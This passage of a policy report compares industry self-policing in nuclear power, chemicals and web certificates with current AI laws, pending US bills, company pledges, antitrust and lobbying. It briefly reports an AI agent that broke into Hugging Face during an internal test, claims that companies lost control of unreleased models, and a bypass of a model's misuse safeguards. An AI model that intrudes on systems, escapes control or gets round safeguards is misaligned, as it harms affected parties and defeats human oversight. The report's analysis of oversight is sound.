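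Foreign governments have copied some of the EU's approach. Like the EU's AI Act, South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, places extra duties on high-impact uses and applies to foreign companies that serve the country's market. But its maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, far below the EU's. The similarity doesn't prove that market pressure was the cause, since lawmakers may simply have found the European law a convenient model.

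The effect on companies is harder to see, because safety practices can spread for other reasons and AI developers can offer different versions in different places more easily than car makers can. In 2024, Meta withheld some multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU, citing uncertainty about regulation. A company that withholds a product from the EU keeps its usual practices elsewhere, so Europeans lose the product without the EU gaining any influence over how the company develops it.

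Retaliation is another obstacle. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and restrictions on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. Barrett and Dannenberg warn that this kind of response can undo a coercive trade agreement. The EU is particularly exposed because it buys most of its advanced AI chips from American designers. Three months later, the European Commission proposed delaying parts of the AI Act. European companies had also lobbied for a delay, so American pressure may not have been decisive.

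The EU can probably make foreign developers document and test the products they sell in Europe, as long as complying costs them less than leaving the market. Control over market access gives the EU much less power over a developer's most advanced internal models.

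## How companies have policed one another in nuclear power, chemicals and web security

Companies can also enforce safety rules on one another. They often understand the technology better than government inspectors do, and one company's accident may turn the public against the whole industry. But each company saves money if it leaves the precautions to others, and few executives like punishing their peers. Nuclear operators and chemical makers in the United States, and the companies that make web browsers, have dealt with this problem in different ways, and their results have varied widely.

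### The nuclear operators' institute

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, and that December the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO. Ellis (2015), in *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, attributes INPO's success partly to an ultimatum that made membership mandatory.

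Nuclear operators feared that another accident would put them all out of business. Taylor and Wolak (2012), in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk in the Financial Services*, quote one chief executive who told the others that each operator was "a hostage of every other licensee". Electricity can come from other sources, so a government could respond to an accident by closing every reactor.

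The Price-Anderson Act limits what nuclear operators owe the public after an accident, but if the damage exceeds the insurance of the plant at fault, all the other operators must contribute. In 1979, when the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), they could owe at most $5 million per reactor, compared with about $158 million today. Fear that their plants would be closed was therefore probably a stronger motive for founding INPO than this shared liability.

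Companies that share a danger have a reason to create a body to police them, but each may still gain by disobeying it. Suppose that each of 25 operators can spend 5 to cut the chance of an accident at its own plant by one percentage point, and that any accident would cost every operator 100. The precaution saves the operator that pays for it only 1 on average, so none would take it alone. If all 25 take it, each pays 5 and saves 25 on average. But an operator that skipped it while the other 24 paid would keep 5 and lose only 1 on average, so the group needs a penalty of more than 4 to make everyone comply.

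INPO inspects each plant about every two years, and its penalties begin with these inspections. According to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied INPO as a model for oil companies, a team of about 20 people spends two weeks at the site. A third are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other companies' plants for that inspection only. INPO matches the industry's salaries, so it can hire people who know as much as those they inspect.

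The team watches the staff at work, tests operators in a simulator and compares the plant with standards that often exceed the legal minimum. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (the best) to 5 (a substantially reduced margin of safety).

Only the plant's owner receives INPO's full report. INPO originally sent its reports to the whole industry, but inspectors wrote them in very cautious language because chief executives worried about what others would do with the information. According to Taylor and Wolak, INPO made the reports confidential so that inspectors could be more candid.

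Once a year, INPO's president shows the chief executives every plant's grade at a closed meeting. An executive whose plant gets a poor grade of 4 has to explain why on the spot. One participant called the method "management by embarrassment".

Low grades also raise the premiums that utilities pay to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which they own jointly and which insures them against damage to their own plants. The insurer requires them to belong to INPO or show that they have equally good oversight from someone else. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) explains that the institute can take its complaints to a company's board and, as a last resort, suspend its membership, which would make insurance harder to get. At the time of the report, INPO had never needed to suspend a member.

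INPO can't close a plant. If it finds serious problems at one, it notifies the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, which has the power to close the plant.

### Peach Bottom

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania showed what INPO could and couldn't do without the regulator. Much of the record comes from a letter that INPO's president, Zack Pate, sent to the directors of Philadelphia Electric, which ran the plant. Austin (1988), the company's president, forwarded it to the NRC.

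The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the US industry's self-regulatory body, found declining performance at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in December 1984. A year later it gave the plant a 5, its worst grade. INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the chief executive of the plant's operator and met him privately, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also complained about the management. After an inspection in October 1986, INPO raised the grade to 4.

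On March 24, 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) received a report that operators were sleeping in the control room. A week later it ordered Philadelphia Electric to shut down the plant. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987) describes operators and shift supervisors who had periodically slept or neglected their duties for at least five months, while managers knew or should have known. The report came from General Electric engineers whom Philadelphia Electric had hired to make its operators more professional. They had first told the utility's management, without success.

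The Deepwater Horizon commission credits INPO's concerns with prompting the shutdown, but the NRC notice and Pate's letter attribute it to the reports of sleeping operators. INPO had known for more than two years that the plant was badly run, yet its inspectors had raised the plant's grade at around the time when, according to the NRC, operators were already sleeping on duty. Inspections that staff know about in advance are a poor way to find out how they behave on the night shift.

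INPO had more influence after the shutdown. Philadelphia Electric blamed the operators and proposed a recovery plan that left its senior management largely in place. In August 1987 Pate told a committee of the company's board that any improvements were unlikely to last. INPO gave the plant another 5 after an inspection in September. In December the company refused to let INPO see the records of its internal investigation, but agreed when Pate insisted. Witnesses described video games and rubber-band fights in the control room, and one time when everyone there was asleep.

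In a letter to the directors dated January 11, 1988, Pate called the situation an embarrassment "to the industry and to the nation" and held corporate management responsible. He also asked the company to send copies to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. The company's president resigned on February 3, according to a chronology by the campaign group TMIA. By April the company had a new chief executive, whom it introduced to the NRC at a meeting recorded in the agency's *Meeting Summary* (1988).

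The NRC allowed the plant to restart in 1989. The shutdown had cost Philadelphia Electric about $250 million, including its share of a $1.25 million fine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. Embarrassment and private letters had failed to change the management while the plant was earning money, but they succeeded once the regulator had closed it and the directors needed someone to tell them what had gone wrong.

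### How much safer the reactors became

The American nuclear industry's record improved after 1979. In the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63 percent of the electricity it could have at full power and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007, according to INPO, the median plant produced more than 91 percent and most plants had no such shutdowns. Workers' collective radiation dose had fallen to a seventh of its earlier level.

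These figures don't show how much INPO contributed to the improvement, because every operator belonged to it, so there were no non-members to compare them with. The NRC also changed its oversight after Three Mile Island. Taylor and Wolak add that mergers put more plants under experienced operators, and that new pricing rules and electricity markets rewarded companies for keeping reactors running. They cite a study in which the risk of an unplanned outage fell most at the plants where it had been highest. This is consistent with peer pressure on the worst performers, but those plants also had the most room to improve.

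INPO's inspections have also missed serious problems since Peach Bottom. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a deep hole in the reactor's steel lid. INPO calls this a defining moment for the industry and had every plant review its safety culture. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has criticised some INPO inspections as not rigorous enough and asked whether a body funded by the industry can be impartial.

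INPO's influence over the industry may be weakening. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reported in April that only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers. Several of the others said they might join later, and one adviser said it was too early to commit before the NRC had settled its rules for small reactors. The NRC's chair has defended plans for fewer inspections by citing the industry's strong safety culture. If new companies stay out of INPO while the regulator relies on it more, some reactors could get less oversight from both.

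### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade body, adopted a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care and required all its members to take part.

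King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), explain how little the programme could enforce. Its codes contained more than 100 management practices, but companies chose their own targets and assessed their own progress. One code required companies to keep reducing waste but didn't specify by how much. A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes but had never done so.

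King and Lenox tested whether members nevertheless cut pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used the emissions reports that American factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency, covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. Of these firms, 130 were members of the programme in 1990 and 160 were members in 1996.

Plants differ in size and in what they make, so King and Lenox estimated how much pollution to expect from a plant of a given size and line of business, weighting each chemical by its toxicity. A plant that emitted more than expected counted as relatively dirty. A firm's score was the average for its plants, with larger plants counting for more.

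Firms that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members. From 1990 on, members also improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms, they found no statistically significant difference in how fast the two groups improved, partly because this method relied only on the few firms that joined or left during the period.

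The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by almost half over the decade. Non-members reduced their emissions faster after 1990, while members continued at about their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped by drawing attention to the companies outside it. They also warn that membership can work as a "smoke screen", because the public cannot tell a careless member from a careful one.

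The comparison could still be unfair to Responsible Care. If firms join because they find pollution hard to reduce and want advice, they will improve slowly even if the programme helps them. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to correct for this with data on 2,735 plants belonging to 1,523 firms between 1988 and 2001. They looked for factors that influenced a firm's decision to join but had no direct effect on pollution at the plant they were studying. For example, regulations that already forced a firm to clean up its plant in New Jersey would make joining cost less, but wouldn't directly reduce pollution at its plant in Louisiana.

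Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that, on average, members' plants showed no reduction in pollution relative to employment compared with similar plants outside the programme. In several versions of the analysis, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution was 7 to 9 percent higher. The average for all plants was falling by about 6 percent a year, so joining would have offset more than a year of progress. The estimates could be wrong if firms spread cleaner technology from one of their plants to another, although statistical tests gave some check on this.

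Responsible Care seems to have done better at preventing accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) applied a similar method to 2,963 plants and found that membership improved plants' accident records. Companies probably need less policing to prevent accidents because an explosion destroys their own equipment and injures their own workers, while most of the harm from pollution falls on other people.

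In 2005 the association made outside certification compulsory, so that members no longer judged only themselves. Li, Khanna and Vidovic's *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* compared 1,136 plants inside and outside the programme between 1996 and 2010, and found that the requirement had no statistically significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents. Serious accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. But certification improves only the detection of failures, and a company that fails an audit has little reason to change if it expects no penalty.

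The programme may have done more to protect the industry's reputation than to protect the environment. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical company harmed other chemical companies more after a major industry crisis, but less once the industry had formed a body to regulate itself. If the public credits companies for joining a programme without checking what they do, membership can weaken the pressure that led them to create it.

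### Browser makers and certificate issuers

In web security, by contrast, the companies that enforce the rules are mostly not the ones that have to follow them. When someone visits a bank's website, the site sends the browser a certificate, a digital document that links the site's name to an encryption key. A company called a certificate authority issues the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the site. The browser accepts the certificate only if it traces back to an issuer on a list of trusted authorities. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla maintain the most important lists.

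Any trusted certificate issuer can normally vouch for any website, so security depends on the least careful issuer. A criminal or a government that obtains a false certificate for a bank can impersonate the bank even if its real certificate came from a different issuer. Browser makers therefore require issuers to follow common rules and undergo regular outside audits. If an issuer breaks the rules, browser makers can update their software to stop trusting it, and visitors to its customers' websites then see a security warning.

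DigiNotar, a Dutch issuer, lost its business this way in 2011. That summer a hacker used its systems to create more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google. In July DigiNotar discovered the break-in and cancelled the false certificates it found, but it didn't warn the browser makers. In late August a user in Iran reported a warning from Google's Chrome browser, which had extra checks for Google's sites. Investigators later found that users at about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran, had encountered the false Google certificate, which could have let someone read their email.

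The main browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted certificate issuers within days, and it went bankrupt about three weeks later. The Dutch government had used DigiNotar for its own online services and had to replace the certificates quickly. At the government's request, Microsoft waited a week before releasing the update that blocked DigiNotar's certificates in the Netherlands. DigiNotar had passed its audits, so the routine checks had failed to catch its problems.

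Symantec was much harder to remove. In 2015 it accounted for almost a third of all valid certificates. That year Google caught it issuing test certificates for Google's sites without permission, and made it record all new certificates in public logs, where anyone could look for mistakes. In January 2017 an outside researcher used such logs to find more improper certificates.

In March 2017, Google's engineers concluded that Symantec had failed to supervise partners that had issued at least 30,000 certificates. Symantec called the figure exaggerated and put the number of faulty certificates at 127. Google and Mozilla still decided to phase out trust in all certificates Symantec had issued under its old system. In August, Symantec agreed to sell its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, for $950 million and a stake in the buyer.

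Chrome stopped accepting the last of Symantec's old certificates in October 2018, about 19 months after Google proposed the phase-out. Mozilla postponed its final step that month because more than 1 percent of the million most popular websites still used them. Suddenly blocking so many sites would have annoyed users, who could have switched to another browser. Symantec's size therefore gave it time to sell its certificate business while it was still worth a great deal.

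By 2024, browser makers were willing to act even when a certificate issuer hadn't been hacked. Early that year Entrust, a long-established US issuer, found errors in about 26,000 certificates and didn't cancel them within the five days that the rules allowed, because doing so would disrupt its customers. In June Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates that autumn, citing six years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve. Mozilla and Apple followed. Existing certificates remained valid until they expired, so customers avoided sudden disruption. Entrust sold its public certificate business to a competitor, Sectigo, in 2025.

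These cases show that the browser makers can punish an issuer, but they don't show how many false certificates the threat of punishment prevents. Public logs have made violations much easier to find. Since 2018 Chrome has required all new public certificates to appear in them, so an issuer's competitors and customers can check its work. Because much of the evidence is public, the browser makers need less cooperation than INPO, which relies on confidentiality to get honest reports.

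Browser makers could abuse their power. Google both issues certificates and judges other issuers, and an issuer it removes cannot appeal to an independent body within the system. In 2024 the European Union passed a law that requires browsers to recognise certain certificates from issuers that its member governments approve. Hundreds of security researchers had warned that an earlier version could stop browsers from removing a dangerous issuer.

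### What made the rules hold

| | Nuclear operators | Chemical companies | Certificate issuers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who can expel a company** | INPO, whose board consists of industry executives | The trade association | Each browser maker, from its own list |
| **Cost of expulsion** | Insurance becomes harder to get | Loss of membership and some reputation | Loss of most of the certificate business |
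| **Effect of one failure on others** | Could lead to the closure of every reactor | Damages the industry's reputation | Endangers any website, but rival issuers may gain customers |
| **Regulator behind the group** | The NRC can close a plant | Regulators enforce the law, but not the programme's codes | None with the same power over browsers' lists |

INPO and the browser makers succeeded in policing companies where someone could both judge a company's conduct and stop it from doing business. The final threat to nuclear operators came from a regulator, while certificate issuers answered to private companies whose browsers could reject their certificates. Fear of a shared disaster was not enough to make companies follow the rules. Chemical companies had that fear after Bhopal, yet members of Responsible Care didn't cut pollution faster than non-members. Nor did policing depend on that fear,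 since certificate issuers could profit from the disgrace of a rival such as DigiNotar or Symantec.

AI developers would find INPO's method hard to copy. Ellis points out that nuclear utilities used nearly identical technology, had few trade secrets and mostly served separate regions. The Deepwater Horizon commission expected the method to be harder to use in offshore oil, where companies compete and might not want inspectors from rival firms to see their methods. AI developers are in a similar position, and competition law may also limit what they can agree to. They could hire independent inspectors instead of borrowing each other's staff, but would still need someone to act on the findings.

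Cloud companies come closest to the browser makers' position because they can refuse service. But Google develops its own frontier models, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in developers that rent their machines, so they would be judging either a competitor or a company they partly own. Cutting off a leading developer would also interrupt services for its customers, so cloud companies would probably be as patient with a large developer as browser makers were with Symantec.

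## How governments and voluntary pledges bind AI companies now

International agreements on AI assume that each government can act against its own developers. A treaty binds states, but private companies train most frontier models, so a state that signs one is promising conduct it doesn't directly control. Suppose two countries, each with five developers, agree on a rule, and each developer independently has a 95 percent chance of keeping it. The chance that all ten keep it is about 60 percent. That is too low for a rule that one violation can defeat, such as a pause in training, even if both governments are sincere.

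### What control of a developer requires

To bind an AI company, a government needs a law that covers dangerous conduct, which may happen long before a model goes on sale. It also needs the right to examine models and records, and staff who can understand what they find. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on a blueprint from OpenAI, a requirement to test models before release is only as strong as the testing agency's ability to keep up with new models. In the United States, that agency is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department.

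Nat Purser, who works for a group that favours compulsory audits, said in the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that it is getting harder to understand why models do what they do.

Finally, the expected penalty has to exceed what the developer gains from a violation. If a developer can earn an extra $200 million by skipping a month of testing, and the regulator has a one-in-four chance of noticing, the fine must exceed $800 million to deter it. The table compares the maximum penalties under current laws for an example developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue.

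| Law | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty | Revenue lost by the example developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3 percent of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | About 11 days |
| California's SB 53 | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | About 10 minutes |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | About 10 to 30 minutes |
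| China's generative AI measures | Cyberspace Administration of China and other agencies | Suspension of the service, plus fines under other laws | Depends on the law and the length of the suspension |

Only the European fine would be large enough to deter the developer in the example. The American state laws rely more on publicity and on companies' reluctance to break the law openly.

### The laws and their enforcement

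Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document how they built them. If a model took more than 10^25 operations to train, its developer must normally also assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed it in 2025, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign but must still comply with the Act.

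The European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules in August 2026. It can demand access to a model, test it and order a developer to withdraw it from the European market. Its AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but many of them worked on research funding and industrial policy.

American states have moved ahead of Congress, as Tam explains in *United States*. California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026. New York's law takes effect a year later, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. SB 53 also requires developers to summarize the risks they find in their internal use of models, which a law covering only products would miss. But it doesn't let the state block a model.

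China's rules, in force since August 2023, give the government more power over chatbots before release. Developers of chatbots that could influence public opinion must first pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. The assessment mainly covers what a chatbot tells people, including on political subjects, and the rules exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public. The government can therefore keep a chatbot off the market, but these rules give it little insight into a dangerous model inside a laboratory.

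China has also enforced its AI rules most visibly. In the first phase of a campaign that began in April 2025, the Cyberspace Administration reported acting against more than 3,500 AI products, many of them small apps. Neither California nor the European Commission appears to have fined a frontier developer under the laws above. The Commission opened an investigation in January 2026 into sexualised images made with xAI's Grok, but under an older law on online platforms.

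An early dispute in California shows why a violation of SB 53 can be hard to prove. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods. SB 53 holds companies to policies they write themselves, so violations are harder to prove when a policy is vague.

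### The suspension of two Anthropic models

The US government showed in June 2026 that it could stop a frontier developer without any of these laws. On June 12, Anthropic received an order to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order relied on export controls and covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company's account, explains that Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and access returned the next day.

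Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's side. The government's letter didn't explain the security concern, but Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's misuse safeguards. The technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the technique exposed a few minor, known flaws that other public models could find without the bypass. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases.

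The government gave few details of its reasons for the order. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable had "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). Without the evidence, outsiders can't tell whether the order prevented a serious danger or was a mistake.

The order was an effective display of power. Anthropic disagreed with it but complied immediately, whereas the Commerce Department took about seventeen months to blacklist Megaspeed after inspecting it. Anthropic is an American company, and its customers reach its models through servers it controls. The government could not have recalled an open-weight model this way.

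The order worked badly as oversight. Government testers had helped examine Fable's safeguards before its launch, but passing those tests did not assure Anthropic that it could keep selling the model. A law written to keep technology from foreigners also cut off Americans' access to the models, and Anthropic had no published standard to meet to restore it.

The lack of a clear process also made the order look political. Anthropic was already suing the government over its treatment in a dispute about military uses of its models, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models*. The lawsuit doesn't prove the order was retaliation, but a published standard would have made that suspicion easier to dismiss. Anthropic and Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favours regulation, both criticised the order but agreed that the government should be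 able to block unsafe models.

### Three bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposed laws. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, is the least prescriptive. Independent organisations would check the models, and the government could block dangerous ones, but the bill would set no binding federal standards for what counts as safe. The July version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). As algorithms improved, increasingly capable models would fall below this fixed threshold.

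Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system. Independent organisations would again do the checking, but the government could keep any advanced model off the market by withholding approval. Developers would have to show that a model was acceptable before releasing it, even if the government had not found a danger.

The SAFE AI Act would give the government the most control. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use and before release. The Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues interpret as the power to ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people.

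Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, but the power to issue emergency orders would begin almost immediately. If Congress passed it early in 2027, companies might not face most of its requirements until the second half of 2028.

Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, may be defined too narrowly to cover the incident that inspired it. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill would let the government order a shutdown and fine a company that defied an emergency order up to $20 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). But it covers only systems offered to others and incidents outside structured testing, and the break-in began during an internal test of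 an unreleased model.

None of these bills is law. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but President Trump has favoured voluntary commitments. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes bipartisan support for rules on frontier models but predicts that divided government will make their scope and timing uncertain.

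### What companies have promised

Voluntary pledges have filled part of the gap. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from the United States, China, Europe and elsewhere promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. Four more joined later. Each company would define what level of risk it considered intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level.

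The signatories did better at keeping their promise to publish frameworks than other voluntary pledges might suggest, but their record was far from perfect. By the end of 2025, the evaluator METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks. xAI released a draft on time, then missed its own deadline for the final version by about three months. In August 2025, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking the commitments by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model before publishing details of its safety tests. Google said it was meeting its public commitments.

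The promise to stop matters more and is harder to check, because each company sets its own limit and can change it. Anthropic did so in February 2026, when it dropped its earlier promise to pause.

Companies may also keep promises less reliably when they are harder to fulfill. In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues used public information to score 16 companies on the commitments they had made to the White House in 2023. The average score was just over 50 percent overall, but only 17 percent for protecting model weights. Some companies may have had good security that they chose not to describe, which would have lowered their scores.

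The September 2026 accord between President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies is also voluntary. It includes internal and external safety audits, according to the Associated Press, and the White House has told developers to hire outside auditors by December 31. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*, but a company that ignores it breaks no law. After the June suspension, a developer might comply anyway, because the government can take its best model off the market in an evening.

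A coalition of advocacy groups told the Senate in September that such commitments go only as far as companies allow. The letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), also accused AI companies of not fully disclosing incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models. An auditor can't fix this if the company decides what the auditor may see.

The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety body, has little power over its members. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. It publishes guidance on testing and safety frameworks and has helped fund outside research. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, which helps developers learn from competitors' discoveries. But the forum doesn't grade its members, as the nuclear operators' institute does, and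 it can't cut them off from customers, as browser makers can.

### Competition law

Developers that agreed to slow down together might also break competition law. American law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to agreements to limit output. A company can face a criminal fine of $100 million or more, its executives can face up to ten years in prison, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

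Safety is a weak defence to an antitrust claim. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The court held that a group can't justify such an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful. Informal approval from officials might not help either. In a 1940 case about petrol prices, the court held that companies gained no immunity even if government employees had known of their scheme and tacitly approved it.

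Courts have reason to be suspicious, because companies have also colluded to delay safer products. In 1969 American car makers settled a government lawsuit accusing them of conspiring to hold back pollution controls. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases beyond the legal minimum.

Competition law usually allows developers to agree on common tests or warn one another about attacks, and each can slow down on its own. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in November that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. A bill described by the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026) would make it easier for developers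 to share information about security threats, with protections against anti-competitive behaviour, though this is a more limited form of cooperation than agreeing to slow down.

Competition law is a serious obstacle to a pause agreed among AI companies, but the problem largely disappears if a government imposes the pause, because companies can obey the same law without agreeing among themselves. Competition law is therefore a poor reason to oppose such a mandate. Companies can also lobby for one together. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research, according to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides.

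### Lobbying and regulatory capture

A regulator is captured when it comes to serve the industry it oversees. AI regulators are at particular risk because developers have most of the expertise and a great deal of money. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for a 2024 study of how companies influence American policy. Fifteen mentioned companies steering the agenda, 13 mentioned advocacy, and 10 mentioned influence over academic research. These figures reflect the experts' concerns and don't measure how often companies succeed.

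The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. After industry opposition and negotiations with the governor, the final law cut the fines by 90 percent and dropped the ban. Lobbying may not explain the whole change, because the governor also wanted the law to match California's.

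AI companies and investors also spend heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state rules, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including OpenAI's president and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Its first target was the RAISE Act's sponsor. By contrast, Anthropic gave $20 million in 2026 to a group that supports AI safeguards.

A government's interest in a company's success can weaken enforcement even when the company does not lobby. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November during the scandal over a suspected Chinese intelligence asset connected to Megaspeed. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the board reinstated him 11 days later, after President Trump lobbied it directly. Trump's administration enforces the export controls on Nvidia's chips but also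 stood to profit from some of the sales to China.

Some critics fear a different kind of capture, in which large companies support strict rules that only they can afford to follow. Current laws give this fear limited support, since SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. This threshold spares small competitors but could miss a small company with a dangerous model.

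Political pressure can also overcome lobbying. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft in September would have overridden state AI laws. The FRONTIER Act originally restricted them too, but none of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws. In an exit poll cited by Lau and colleagues, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their midterm vote.

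How governments organise testing also affects the risk of capture. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, because there are only about five frontier laboratories to examine, government testers could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. Government testers would not depend on developers for fees, but they would still answer to politicians who may want those developers to win.

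### Whether one country can enforce alone

Opponents of unilateral regulation argue that strict rules would drive companies abroad or let foreign rivals overtake them. Concern about rivals influences governments. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the American think tank CSIS, describes how the Trump administration has focused on winning the AI race, particularly against China, and on removing rules it considers burdensome.

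A frontier developer cannot easily leave the United States, because it depends on huge data centres, scarce staff and a steady supply of chips, and the US government can restrict exports of both chips and models. A company that moved abroad but kept selling to Americans would probably still have to comply with the July version of the FRONTIER Act, which covered any developer operating in "interstate or foreign commerce".

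The danger that rivals will catch up is more serious, and it depends on how long the rules delay each model. Amodei has proposed a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before developers use a powerful new model to build its successor. If American companies lead by about six months, as MIRI estimated, and their rivals never wait, a delay of that length with each generation would use up the lead after two or three. Faster chips or better research could restore part of it. Tests that run alongside a company's other work would cause much less delay, so the US government could probably enforce them on its own for years. A lasting limit on the pace of development would eventually require China to accept one too.

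## Human bad actors outside the rules and among the enforcers

Even a rule that the United States and China both accept has to work against people who never meant to follow it. These include terrorists and criminals, as well as insiders at a developer or government agency who could steal a model or secretly alter it. The executives and political leaders who run the oversight are also a danger, because the powers that let them stop misuse could also help them silence critics or stay in office.

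An insider may work for the people meant to prevent attacks. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory, had sent them. Ivins died before prosecutors could bring charges, and a National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone didn't prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, both the anthrax and the skill for the attack came from a programme meant to defend the public.

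A measure against one of these groups can strengthen another.

| Measure | Outsiders | Insiders | People in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Keep model weights secret** | Can't easily get a model without safeguards | Have something more valuable to steal | Gain sole control of the strongest models |
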